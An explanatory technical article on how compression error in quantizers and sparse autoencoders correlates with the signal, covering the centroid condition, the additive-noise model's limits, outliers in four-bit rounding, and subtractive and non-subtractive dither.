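# Signal-correlated error in compressed neural representations

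## Compression error and the ways it can depend on the signal

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, or vectors, and computes on them layer by layer. Engineers who run large networks often round these numbers to a few bits each to save memory. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks reach their answers, often approximate each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. In both cases, the original number or vector is the signal, x, its approximation is the reconstruction, x̂, and the difference between them is the error, e = x − x̂.

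The error e can sometimes be treated as random noise that is unrelated to x and cancels out over enough inputs. But when a compressor minimizes squared error, e is correlated with x, and a few lines of algebra give the exact sign and size of the correlation.

### Activations, quantizers and sparse autoencoders

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike its weights, they change from input to input. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of activations for each token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of entries in a small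 model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Apart from a normalization step, every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. If we replace x in the stream with x̂, leaving an error e = x − x̂, a later layer that would have computed the weighted sum w·x computes w·x̂ = w·x − w·e, so any regularity in e carries over directly into that layer. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, also compute a key vector and a value vector for each token. The model stores these for earlier tokens in its KV cache, which is often compressed because it grows with the length of the text.

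The simplest compressor is a scalar quantizer, which divides the number line into cells and replaces every number in a cell with a single value, the cell's level. Gray and Neuhoff's survey *Quantization* (1998) defines a uniform quantizer as one whose levels are equally spaced, with cell boundaries midway between them. Rounding to the nearest integer is an example. With a step Δ between levels, the rule is x̂ = Δ·round(x/Δ), and b bits can represent 2ᵇ levels. Within the range that the levels cover, the error never exceeds Δ/2 in size, and when Δ is small its mean square is about Δ²/12. The quantizer clips numbers beyond the outermost levels to the nearest level, so their error has no upper limit. According to *PolarQuant* (Vicentino, 2026), a model with nine billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 5 to 6 gigabytes at four.

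A sparse autoencoder (SAE) compresses in another sense. Researchers suspect that networks represent many more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. This is superposition, which Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, define as compression beyond the lossless limit. An SAE is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It has more latents (learned units) than the activation has entries, but on any one input only a few of them are active, so that a handful of numbers describes the whole vector. In the standard design, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) set out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

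f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

For each latent, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds an offset. ReLU, the selection rule here, sets negative results to zero, which gives the latent's coefficient. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁ over a large set of activations. The squared distance term pushes the reconstruction x̂ toward x, and the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, pushes most of them to zero.

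The L1 penalty grows with the size of the coefficients as well as their number, so the trained SAE underestimates the coefficients it uses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a single latent whose correct coefficient is 1. With λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½. Later designs therefore changed the selection rule. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold. TopK, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, which makes the penalty unnecessary and leaves squared error as the whole loss. Under TopK, each latent's output depends on the values of the other latents, so it can't be computed separately. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained with TopK (k = 64) on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then replaced TopK with a shared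 threshold that left k latents active per token on average. BatchTopK, used for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B activations. During training, the reconstruction of one activation therefore depends on the others in its batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so x̂ depends only on x.

Interpretability researchers care whether e depends on x because they explain the model in terms of x̂ and set e aside. If e were patternless noise, the explanation would be incomplete but would represent all the features in x roughly equally well. If e contains a predictable part of the signal, the explanation systematically understates some features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides evidence of this, reporting that a linear function of the activation predicts a large fraction of the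 SAE error vectors. Engineers care because most of a model's computation consists of inner products, which are sums of thousands of small terms. Independent errors in those terms largely cancel, whereas errors correlated with the signal add up. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) designed *TurboQuant*, a quantizer for KV caches and search indexes, around this difference. One version keeps squared error small, and the other estimates inner products without systematic error.

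### Four properties of the error

Describing error loosely as "random" or "unbiased" conflates four properties. In what follows, E denotes an average, Var the variance and Cov the covariance. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when neither helps predict the other linearly.

- The error is independent of the signal if its distribution is the same whatever x is.
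- It is conditionally unbiased if E[e | x] = 0 for every fixed x, where the average runs over the compressor's own randomness.
- It is uncorrelated with the signal if Cov(e, x) = 0, where the average runs over signals as well.
- It is uncorrelated with the reconstruction if Cov(e, x̂) = 0.

An independent error with mean zero is conditionally unbiased, and a conditionally unbiased error is uncorrelated with the signal, since E[e·x] = E[x·E[e | x]] = 0. Neither converse holds. For example, a compressor might round each number x between 0 and 1 up to 1 with probability x and down to 0 otherwise. At x = 0.3, the error is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, so its mean is zero, as it is at every other x. The error is therefore conditionally unbiased, but it is not independent of the signal because its spread changes with x. The error is always zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and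 it is ±0.5 at x = 0.5.

An error can be uncorrelated with the signal and still be completely determined by it. Suppose the signal x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the compressor keeps only the sign and returns ±5/3. The error e, which is the signal minus the returned value, is −2/3 when x is 1 and 1/3 when x is 2, with the signs reversed for negative x. The average of e·x is (−2/3 + 2/3)/2 = 0, so the error is uncorrelated with the signal. But x determines e exactly, and both the error and its average given x are nonzero at every value of x.

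Any deterministic compressor, meaning one that always returns the same x̂ for the same x, has an error that is a function of x. Akyol and Rose (2012), in *On Constrained Randomized Quantization*, conclude that such a quantizer can make its error uncorrelated with the source but never independent of it, except in the trivial cases where it loses nothing or shifts every signal by the same constant. Ordinary rounding and trained SAEs are both deterministic, so describing their error as noise can only be a claim about averages over many signals, and the claim may hold for one collection of signals and fail for another. Gray and Neuhoff trace the habit of calling this error noise to Bennett, who showed in 1948 that with fine steps and smooth signal distributions, a quantizer's error has little correlation with the signal and a nearly flat spectrum. This result led to an "additive noise" model,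 which, as Gray and Neuhoff point out, hides the fact that the noise depends on the signal. Making the error strictly independent of the signal requires added randomness, such as dither, which is noise that the engineer mixes in before quantizing.

The remaining property, being uncorrelated with the reconstruction, sounds like a variant of being uncorrelated with the signal. It is in fact a rival to it. Since x = x̂ + e,

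Cov(e, x) = Cov(e, x̂) + Var(e).

The error's covariances with the signal and the output cannot both be zero unless the error has no variance. A designer who wants error uncorrelated with the signal must therefore accept error correlated with the output, and vice versa. In the example with levels ±5/3, Cov(e, x) is zero and Cov(e, x̂) is −5/18, the negative of the error's variance.

### Why the most accurate compressor shrinks the signal

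Minimizing squared error determines which of the two covariances vanishes. When a quantizer's cells are fixed, only the levels remain to be chosen. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, differentiated the mean squared error with respect to each level and set the result to zero. The errors within each cell must then average to zero, so each level must be the mean of the signals in its cell. This is the centroid condition. A quantizer that also has its cell boundaries halfway between neighbouring levels meets both of the usual conditions for an optimum and is called a Lloyd-Max quantizer.

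The rest follows in three steps. If each reconstruction is the mean of the signals that the compressor maps to it, then E[x | x̂] = x̂, and therefore E[e | x̂] = 0: among all the signals that share one reconstruction, the errors cancel. Multiplying by x̂, which is constant within such a group, and averaging over the groups gives E[e·x̂] = 0. The error also averages to zero overall, so Cov(e, x̂) = 0, and the identity above becomes

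Cov(e, x) = Var(e).

The right-hand side is positive whenever compression loses anything, so the error of the most accurate compressor is positively correlated with the signal. Their covariance equals the mean squared error. Gray and Neuhoff state the same result (with a minus sign, because they define the error as x̂ − x) and remark that people often assume instead that the error is uncorrelated with the input.

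A positive covariance between e and x means that the reconstruction tends to fall short where x is large, so x − x̂ tends to be positive there. This shrinkage appears in the variance of the reconstruction, Var(x̂) = Var(x) − Var(e), which is always less than that of the signal. It also appears in the slope of the best straight line for predicting x̂ from x, which is Cov(x̂, x)/Var(x) = 1 − Var(e)/Var(x). The ratio Var(e)/Var(x) is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a standard measure of how much a compressor loses, so the slope is 1 − FVU. The correlation coefficient between e and x is the square root of the FVU.

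Intuitively, this is because a compressor that has discarded information minimizes squared error by shifting its output toward the average of what the signal might have been, much as a forecaster predicts less extreme temperatures than the ones that occur. This shift can be very small. Suppose the signal follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the cell from 0.75 to 1.25, a uniform quantizer with Δ = 0.5 puts its level at 1. A formula that Vicentino gives for Gaussian signals puts the centroid at 0.979, slightly lower because the bell curve slopes downward there and more of the signals lie in the inner half of the cell. These small inward shifts across all the cells determine whether the error is correlated with the signal. Gray and Neuhoff describe the error of a fine uniform quantizer, whose levels sit at the midpoints, as approximately uncorrelated with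 the signal.

The argument also applies to an SAE, whose coefficients vary continuously instead of sorting signals into cells, because it needs less than the full centroid condition. With the encoder fixed, choosing the decoder's directions and offset to minimize squared error is an ordinary least-squares regression of x on the coefficients. The errors of such a regression average to zero and are uncorrelated with every coefficient. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so the error is uncorrelated with it too, and Cov(e, x) = Var(e) still holds. How close a real SAE comes to this optimum depends on its training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure the departure with γ, the mean of ‖x̂‖² divided by the mean of x̂·x. Since x = x̂ + e, γ is 1 when e·x̂ averages to zero and below 1 when that average is positive. In their tests, SAEs with the L1 penalty had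 γ below 1, and their Gated design, which applies the penalty only to the choice of latents, had γ close to 1.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in a footnote that even when γ = 1, an SAE with some remaining error must produce reconstructions with a smaller mean squared norm than its inputs. Minimizing squared error causes this shrinkage. The L1 penalty adds more, and better training removes only the added part.

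For vectors, the identity holds along each direction. For any fixed weight vector w, the slope of w·x̂ on w·x is 1 − Var(w·e)/Var(w·x). A compressor can have a low overall FVU and still lose half the variance along a particular direction, in which case whatever depends on that direction receives, on average, half the correct value. Because the shrinkage is uneven across directions, multiplying the whole reconstruction by one constant would not undo it.

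### One bit per number

The smallest quantizer, which keeps only the signal's sign, illustrates all of this numerically. Its two cells are the positive and negative half-lines. For a Gaussian signal with mean 0 and variance 1, the centroid of the positive half is √(2/π), or 0.798, so the levels that minimize mean squared error are ±0.798. Max solved this case by hand and tabulated a mean squared error of 0.363, which is 1 − 2/π.

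The average of x·x̂ is 0.798 times the average of |x|, which is also 0.798, so the product is 0.637. Hence Cov(e, x) = 1 − 0.637 = 0.363, which by the identity equals the mean squared error. The correlation coefficient between e and x is √0.363, about 0.60, and the slope of x̂ on x is 0.637. The error is −0.70 at x = 0.1, zero at x = 0.798, and 1.20 at x = 2. It rises steadily with x on each side of zero and drops by 1.6 as x goes from negative to positive.

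Using more bits weakens the effect without changing its form. The errors in the table below are Max's values for the best quantizer of a Gaussian signal with variance 1, and the other columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Bits | Mean squared error | Correlation of e with x | Slope of x̂ on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3634 | 0.60 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.1175 | 0.34 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.0345 | 0.19 | 0.965 |
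| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.998 |

At four bits the slope is within one percent of 1, which is close enough to unbiased for many purposes. The correlation falls more slowly because it is a square root.

A linear reader is any computation that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, such as a layer of the network or a researcher's probe. When a linear reader follows the one-bit quantizer, each number contributes w·x̂ to the sum, where x̂ is 0.637x plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with x and has variance 0.23. The remainder behaves like noise in a sum over many inputs, but the factor 0.637 does not. A researcher who regresses w·x̂ on x to estimate how strongly the output responds to x will get 0.637w, and using a million values of x instead of a thousand will only narrow the margin of error.

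The error averages to zero over all signals, and also over all signals with the same reconstruction. It does not average to zero over signals with the same x, or in any average that gives more weight to large x, and those averages matter for what the network does with a given signal. For example, x̂ = 0.798 is an unbiased forecast of x because the signals reconstructed as 0.798 have a mean of 0.798. But it is far too small as a replacement for a signal of 2, and by the same amount every time that signal occurs.

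Summing over coordinates does not average out the error either. Suppose a vector x has 128 independent standard Gaussian entries, each quantized to one bit, and the reader's weights equal x itself, as is roughly the case when an attention query closely matches a stored key. The exact inner product x·x is about 128. An independent error with the same mean square, 0.363 per entry, would typically shift it by about 7 in either direction. The actual error lowers it by about 46 on average, with a standard deviation of 11. With four times as many entries, the independent error would only double, to about 14, while the average shortfall would quadruple, to about 186.

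Zandieh and colleagues derive the same factor for the version of TurboQuant that minimizes squared error. This version first applies a random rotation to each vector, which makes the coordinates nearly Gaussian whatever the vector was. At one bit per coordinate, the inner product of any fixed y with x̂, averaged over rotations, is 2/π (about 0.637) times the inner product of y with x. This holds for every signal, so collecting more signals does not reduce the bias. Their one-bit remedy, QJL, also keeps only signs, here the signs of random Gaussian combinations of the coordinates. It scales up the reconstruction so that, for a vector of length 1, its average over the random combinations is exactly x. The error is therefore conditionally unbiased, though still not independent of the signal.

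Papers in this literature define "unbiased" differently. Gray and Neuhoff call a quantizer unbiased if its output has the same overall mean as its input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call an SAE unbiased if γ = 1. In *TurboQuant*, Zandieh and colleagues require the inner product to be right on average for each fixed pair of vectors. The one-bit quantizer with levels ±0.798 meets the first two definitions but not the third, because its inner products are off by 36 percent on average.

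Scaling up the reconstruction levels can remove the shrinkage, but it increases the mean squared error. Akyol and Rose proved that the best deterministic quantizer with error uncorrelated with the signal has the same cells as the ordinary optimum, with every level multiplied by one constant (for vectors, by one matrix). For the one-bit Gaussian quantizer, the constant is π/2. The levels move from ±0.798 to ±1.253, the slope of x̂ on x becomes 1, and the mean squared error rises from 0.363 to 0.571. The error is now negatively correlated with the reconstruction, which has a larger variance than the signal. The error is still a function of x, so a signal of 0.1 is always reconstructed as 1.253. According to *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), two versions of EDEN, an earlier quantizer that also starts with a random rotation, differ only in this choice of scale.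 One multiplies the final reconstruction by the factor that minimizes squared error, and the other by the factor that removes the bias.

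## When quantization error is independent of the signal, and how dither makes it so

When a quantizer minimizes squared error, its error is correlated with the signal because each level is the mean of the signals in its cell. Ordinary rounding places the levels at the midpoints of equal cells of width Δ, whatever the distribution of the signal x. The covariance of the error e and x can then be positive, negative or practically zero, depending on how the signal is spread over the cells. In most calculations, engineers assume it is zero by modeling the error as noise that is independent of x and uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with variance Δ²/12. The error of a deterministic quantizer that loses information is never independent of the signal, but this model still predicts averages almost perfectly for some signals, while failing badly for others.

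### Bennett's fine-step conditions

In his 1948 argument for the model, Bennett assumed that the step Δ is small and that the density of x, which describes how probable each value is, changes little across a cell. Then x is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the cell, so the error is roughly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. A uniform error over that range has mean zero and a mean square of Δ²/12.

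Rigorous proofs that quantization error behaves approximately like white noise appeared only between 1996 and 2005. Gray (2015) lists their assumptions in the talk *A Partial Hstry of Losy Compression* [sic]. The signal must have a fixed, smooth distribution over a finite range, any two of its samples must have a fixed, smooth joint distribution, and the quantizer must cover the range with small, equal steps. The error is then approximately uniform, approximately uncorrelated with the signal and approximately white, meaning that the errors of different samples are uncorrelated with each other. Gray calls this the weak white noise model because it does not require independence.

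Gray complains that most papers adopt the model without checking these conditions, and that its predictions can then be "wildly inaccurate". He singles out quantizers inside a feedback loop, whose past outputs help determine their next inputs. Their input distribution changes as the step shrinks, so the proofs do not apply, and Gray knows of no other rigorous justification for using the model there. Some papers do state the condition. *A Scaling Law for Bandwidth Under Quantization* (Kalcher and Dubcek, 2026) derives how much usable bandwidth each extra bit adds to a digitized signal, and restricts the law to bit depths at which the quantization noise is roughly white.

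### Widrow's condition and the exact one

Bennett's conditions concern the limit of small steps, and they don't determine how small a step is small enough. An exact answer comes from where the signal x falls within its cell. Cutting the density of x at the cell boundaries, overlaying the strips and adding them gives the density of the error, so the error is uniform exactly when this sum is flat.

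The characteristic function of x, Φ(u) = E[exp(iux)], turns flatness into a formula. It is the Fourier transform of the density, and at u = 2πk/Δ it measures how strongly the signal favours some positions within a cell over others, using waves that repeat k times per cell. The stack is flat if and only if all these waves average to zero:

Φ(2πk/Δ) = 0 for every integer k other than 0.

Sripad and Snyder published this necessary and sufficient condition in 1977. They also gave the corresponding condition for the errors of two samples to be uniform and independent of each other.

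Widrow had found a stronger condition in the 1950s, namely that Φ(u) is zero everywhere beyond a limit just below 2π/Δ. He treated quantization as a kind of sampling. Just as engineers can recover a sound wave from samples if it contains no frequencies above half the sampling rate, they can recover the density of x from the probabilities of the quantizer's levels if Φ is zero beyond π/Δ. Widrow, Kollár and Liu (1996) demonstrate this in *Statistical Theory of Quantization* using the ages of the US population in the 1992 census data. From a histogram with ten-year bars, they interpolate a curve that closely follows the original one-year histogram.

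The wider limit, 2π/Δ, makes the error uniform and uncorrelated with the signal, but it is not enough to recover the density. Under either limit, the average of any product of powers of x and e is the same as if e were uniform noise independent of x, even though x determines e exactly.

The Sripad–Snyder condition guarantees that the error is uniform, but not that it is uncorrelated with the signal. Suppose x is uniform over the single cell from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. The condition holds and the error is uniform, but the quantizer always returns 0, so the error equals the signal and their correlation is 1. If x is instead uniform over M whole cells, the midpoint of each cell is the mean of the signals in it. The identity Cov(e, x) = Var(e) from the previous section therefore applies, and the correlation is 1/M, or about 0.06 with 16 levels.

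Practical signals rarely satisfy Widrow's condition exactly. *Quantization and Dither* (Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy, 1992), a survey for audio engineers, points out that a signal with a finite range never can. In practice, it matters how close Φ comes to zero at 2π/Δ and its multiples.

### A sine wave that turns into its own harmonics

Lipshitz and colleagues simulate the rounding of a pure 1 kHz tone that spans four steps from trough to peak, and show that the noise model fails. Traces of the tone are visible in the error. The output spectrum, which under the noise model would have one peak above a flat floor, has many sharp peaks at multiples of 1 kHz, which listeners hear as distortion. These peaks appear because the error is a function of the signal, so it repeats every millisecond as the signal does, and a waveform that repeats every millisecond contains only multiples of 1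 kHz. Sampling the sound 44,100 times a second folds the highest multiples back down, which adds some peaks at other frequencies.

A quieter tone fares worse. If its peaks stay below Δ/2, every sample rounds to zero, and the error is the whole tone.

### How fast the correlation vanishes for a Gaussian signal

For a Gaussian signal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the covariance has an exact formula. Plotted against x, the error of a uniform quantizer with a level at zero is a sawtooth. It rises from −Δ/2 to Δ/2 across each cell and then drops back. A book appendix, *Limits of Applicability of the Theory*, gives its Fourier series, which with the sign of e = x − x̂ reads

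e = (Δ/π) [sin(2πx/Δ) − ½ sin(4πx/Δ) + ⅓ sin(6πx/Δ) − …].

To get the covariance, multiply each term by x and average. For a Gaussian signal, the average of x·sin(ux) is uσ² exp(−u²σ²/2). Setting u = 2πk/Δ in the k-th term gives

Cov(e, x) = 2σ² Σ (−1)^(k+1) exp(−2π²k²σ²/Δ²), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The exponential is the signal's characteristic function at 2πk/Δ, so the formula measures how far the signal is from meeting Widrow's condition. The transition is abrupt because the exponent contains σ²/Δ² multiplied by 2π², which is nearly 20. The slope in the table is that of the best straight line for predicting x̂ from x, as in the previous section.

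| Step Δ | Correlation of e with x | Slope of x̂ on x | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.00000002 | 1.000 | 0.083σ² |
| 2σ | 0.025 | 0.986 | 0.33σ² |
| 2.67σ | 0.17 | 0.875 | 0.55σ² |
| 4σ | 0.61 | 0.432 | 0.86σ² |

When the quantization step equals the signal's standard deviation σ, most values round to one of three levels, yet the correlation between the error and the signal is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. When the step is 4σ, the roughly 95 percent of values within 2σ of zero round to 0, and nearly all the rest become ±4σ. The reconstruction then keeps on average 43 percent of the signal.

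With a uniform quantizer, a large error can therefore be only weakly correlated with the signal. At a step of 2σ, the mean squared error is almost three times that of Max's best two-bit quantizer, but the correlation is less than a tenth as large (0.025 against 0.34). If zero lies on a boundary between two cells instead of on a level, the signs in the series no longer alternate and the correlation becomes negative. The quantizer then exaggerates the signal, because even the smallest values move out to ±Δ/2.

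The Gaussian distribution is a favourable case. According to Widrow and colleagues, the characteristic functions of other distributions usually fall off much more slowly, so for those distributions the quantization step must be much smaller than the standard deviation before the noise model holds.

Even where the model holds, it describes only averages over the whole distribution. *Limits of Applicability of the Theory* illustrates this with a recording of a slowly varying Gaussian signal whose standard deviation equals the step (the first row of the table). For more than half a second, the signal stays inside one cell and the output does not change, so the error follows the signal exactly, apart from a constant. Such stretches cancel over the full recording, but a listener hears each one as it happens.

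Nearly identical signals also have correlated errors. The same Fourier series shows that at Δ = σ, two Gaussian signals with a correlation of 0.99 have errors with a correlation of about 0.44. If the signals have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.01. Averaging over many nearly identical inputs therefore removes much less error than the noise model predicts.

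### What one outlier does to the other numbers

Four-bit rounding seems to produce error that is almost uncorrelated with the signal. If 16 levels cover the range from −4σ to 4σ, the 15 steps between them are 0.53σ wide, and the formula gives a correlation below 10⁻²⁸. The remaining correlation comes from the rare values beyond the range, which the quantizer clips.

However, the range often depends on the largest number present, because a common way to quantize a block of numbers is to spread the levels between its extremes so that nothing gets clipped. Suppose the block is a neural network's activation vector with one entry at 20σ, where σ is the standard deviation of all the others. Four bits must then cover ±20σ, which makes the step 40σ/15, or 2.67σ. Two bits spread over ±4σ give the same step, so the outlier effectively reduces the precision of the ordinary entries from four bits to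 two.

The third row of the table describes the ordinary entries. With a level at zero, about 82 percent of them round to 0. Their mean squared error is 23 times what it was, the error's correlation with the signal is 0.17, and a later layer that takes a weighted sum of these entries receives on average seven eighths of the correct value. The outlier is accurate to within 7 percent. If the outlier grows from 20σ to 30σ, the step reaches 4σ and the bottom row applies to the ordinary entries. The correlation is then 0.61, and the later layer receives on average less than half the correct value.

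Whether quantization error correlates with the signal therefore depends on the size of the step relative to the spread of the values that matter, not on the number of bits alone.

### Adding noise and taking it away again

All the conditions so far restrict the signal, which the engineer seldom controls. Dither moves the restriction to a quantity that the engineer does control. Before quantizing x, the engineer adds a random number v, drawn independently of x, so that the quantizer Q receives x + v. In subtractive dither, the decoder then subtracts the same v:

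x̂ = Q(x + v) − v, and so e = (x + v) − Q(x + v).

Roberts introduced the method in the early 1960s to improve digitized pictures. He added uniform noise one quantization step wide to a video signal, subtracted the same noise after quantization, and found that the remaining error was uniformly distributed and independent of the picture.

Schuchman, a student of Widrow's, explained why. Schuchman (1964), in *Dither Signals and Their Effect on Quantization Noise*, derived the condition that v must meet, which is the Sripad–Snyder condition applied to the dither:

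Φ_v(2πk/Δ) = 0 for every integer k other than 0.

If this condition holds and x + v never leaves the quantizer's range, the error is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and independent of x, whatever the distribution of x. The condition is also necessary. For any fixed x, the error is the rounding error of x + v, whose characteristic function is exp(iux)Φ_v(u). The first factor is never zero, so the product vanishes at the required points exactly when Φ_v does. The error then has the same uniform distribution for every fixed x, so it is independent of x. The book chapter *Dither* compares the dither to the filter engineers apply before sampling a sound to remove the frequencies that sampling would garble.

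For uniform dither, independence can be shown without a Fourier transform. Let Δ = 1 and x = 0.3, and draw v uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. Then x + v is uniform between −0.2 and 0.8. Values below 0.5 round to 0, leaving an error between −0.2 and 0.5. The rest round to 1, leaving an error between −0.5 and −0.2. Together, these errors cover the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 uniformly. Changing x moves the point where the two ranges meet but doesn't change the error's distribution, because an interval one step wide always covers every position within a cell exactly once.

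Uniform dither meets the condition only if its width is a whole number of quantization steps. Dither half a step wide, for example, fails because it leaves some positions within a step uncovered. Schuchman found infinitely many dithers that satisfy the condition and judged uniform dither one step wide the most useful.

When Lipshitz and colleagues repeated their simulation with this dither, the extra harmonics disappeared, leaving the 1 kHz tone and a flat noise floor with total power Δ²/12. Subtractive dither therefore makes the noise model exactly true without raising the error variance above the model's assumed value.

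### Leaving the noise in

Many systems cannot subtract the dither v because the decoder does not have access to it. With non-subtractive dither, the reconstruction is x̂ = Q(x + v), and the error includes both the dither and the rounding error.

The total error of a non-subtractive system can never be independent of the signal, because the output always lies on one of the quantizer's levels. With Δ = 1, the possible errors are 0.3, −0.7, 1.3 and so on for x = 0.3, but 0.4, −0.6, 1.4 and so on for x = 0.4. Lipshitz et al. and Gray both complain that engineers confuse subtractive and non-subtractive dither. Gray traces one instance to a major textbook, which applies Schuchman's result to the total error of a non-subtractive system.

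The dither can make chosen moments of the error, such as its mean and variance, the same for every x. Lipshitz and colleagues give the exact condition. Let G(u) be Φ_v(u) multiplied by sin(uΔ/2)/(uΔ/2), the characteristic function of a uniform variable one step wide. The average of eᵐ is the same for every x if and only if the m-th derivative of G is zero at 2πk/Δ for every nonzero integer k.

Summing n independent uniform dithers, each one step wide, makes G the (n + 1)-th power of that function. Its first n derivatives vanish at the required points, so the first n moments of the error no longer depend on x. Each dither adds Δ²/12 to the variance.

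With n = 1, the error has mean zero for every x, but its variance still depends on x. With n = 2, the dither has a triangular density that runs from −Δ to Δ, and both the mean and the variance are constant, but the error's distribution still depends on x. If x lies exactly on a level, the error is 0 with probability ¾ and ±Δ with probability ⅛ each. If x lies halfway between two levels, the error is ±Δ/2 with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is Δ²/4 in both cases, but the average of e⁴ is four times as large in the first.

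Lipshitz and colleagues report that triangular dither achieves this with the smallest possible variance, though that is still three times the variance of subtractive dither. In informal listening tests on music and test tones, they found that triangular dither sounded like steady noise unrelated to the input, whereas with uniform non-subtractive dither the noise level rose and fell with the signal. Record producers had already reached the same conclusion. Gray says triangular dither was first used commercially on Fleetwood Mac's 1979 album *Tusk*, after uniform dither had failed.

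### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding is equivalent to the case n = 1. If x lies a fraction p of the way from one level to the next, stochastic rounding rounds it up with probability p and otherwise down. Ordinary rounding of x + v, with v uniform over one step, does the same, because x + v lands above the midpoint between the two levels with probability p. The unbiased compressor in the previous section, which rounded numbers between 0 and 1 to either 0 or 1, is an example of stochastic rounding.

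The error therefore averages to zero for each fixed x. This property is called conditional unbiasedness, and *The Application of Dither to the Quantization of Speech Signals* gives it as the aim of dithering. The variance for a given x is Δ²p(1 − p), which is zero when x is on a level and rises to Δ²/4 when x is halfway between levels. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere in a cell, the variance averages Δ²/6, twice that of plain rounding, as *Distortion-Controlled Dithering with Reduced Recompression Rate* (Kasher, Tinston and Spasojevic, 2024) notes.

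A mean error of zero matters most when a computation repeatedly reuses its own rounded results. Kar and Moura (2007), in *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks*, study sensors that each start with a number and try to agree on the average. In each round, every sensor mixes its number with rounded copies of its neighbours' numbers. Without dither, the rounding errors are not random. They can accumulate without bound if the mixing weights shrink slowly over the rounds, and the process may stop before the sensors agree if the weights shrink quickly. Adding dither that meets Schuchman's condition solves this, even without subtracting it afterwards. Kar and Moura prove that the sensors then converge to a common value, and that suitable weights can bring this value as close to the true average as desired, however coarse the quantization step, although convergence is slower.

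The sum of products from the previous section shows the tradeoff. Here x is a vector of 128 independent Gaussian entries with σ = 1, and x̂ is x quantized with a coarse step of Δ = 4. The correct value of x·x̂ is about 128. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the shortfall, calculated from the formulas above.

| Method | Mean squared error per entry | Average shortfall in x·x̂ | Standard deviation |
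|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 0.86 | 73 | 15 |
| Subtractive uniform dither | 1.33 | 0 | 13 |
| Stochastic rounding | 2.19 | 0 | 21 |
| Triangular dither, not subtracted | 4.00 | 0 | 23 |

Plain rounding has the smallest error per entry and by far the worst sum, and its disadvantage grows with the number of entries.

The dithered reconstructions have a high mean squared error, however. A compressor that returned 0 for every entry would have an error of 1, less than any of the three. Shrinking the output would reduce the error. Multiplying the subtractively dithered reconstruction by 0.43, for example, lowers its error from 1.33 to 0.57, but the sum x·x̂ then again falls short by 57 percent on average.

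### Vectors and lattices

Subtractive dither also works for quantizers that round whole vectors. A lattice is a regular grid of points in several dimensions, such as the corners of a tiling by squares or the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. A lattice quantizer returns the lattice point nearest to its input. The cell around the origin contains every point closer to the origin than to any other lattice point, and copies of this cell tile the space.

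If the dither v is uniform over the cell around the origin and independent of x, the crypto lemma implies that x + v, minus the lattice point nearest to it, is also uniform over that cell and independent of x. This difference is the error e of subtractive dither, so the error is independent of the signal in any number of dimensions. The proof is the same as for the interval. Adding a fixed x shifts the cell, and subtracting the nearest lattice points moves the shifted cell back in pieces that fill the original cell exactly once. The name comes from cryptography, where adding a uniformly random key (here the dither) to a message (the signal), with wraparound, gives a result that is independent of the message.

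Information theorists use this because it holds for any step size and any signal. Ziv showed that plain uniform rounding with subtractive dither, followed by lossless compression, needs at most about 0.75 bits per sample more than the best possible compressor with the same mean squared error. Zamir and Feder extended the approach to lattices, whose cells can be rounder than a cube and so keep the error smaller. In the plane, hexagonal cells have a mean squared error about 4 percent lower than square cells of the same area. With hexagonal cells, the entries of e are no longer independent of one another, but the vector e is still independent of x.

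Quantizers with unequal steps are harder to dither because no single dither width fits every step. Akyol and Rose first pass the signal through a curve that makes the steps equal, then apply dither and undo the curve. The error is independent of the signal before the curve is undone but generally not afterwards, because undoing the curve stretches the error more where the original steps were wide.

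### Where the guarantees stop

Schuchman's theorem requires that the signal plus dither, x + v, stay within the quantizer's range. Beyond the outermost level, the error grows with the signal and has the same sign, so clipping always raises the correlation between them, and dither cannot remove this effect. Dither makes clipping slightly more likely because it widens the range of the quantizer's input. Triangular dither needs a full step of headroom at each end, which takes up two of the 15 steps of a four-bit quantizer.

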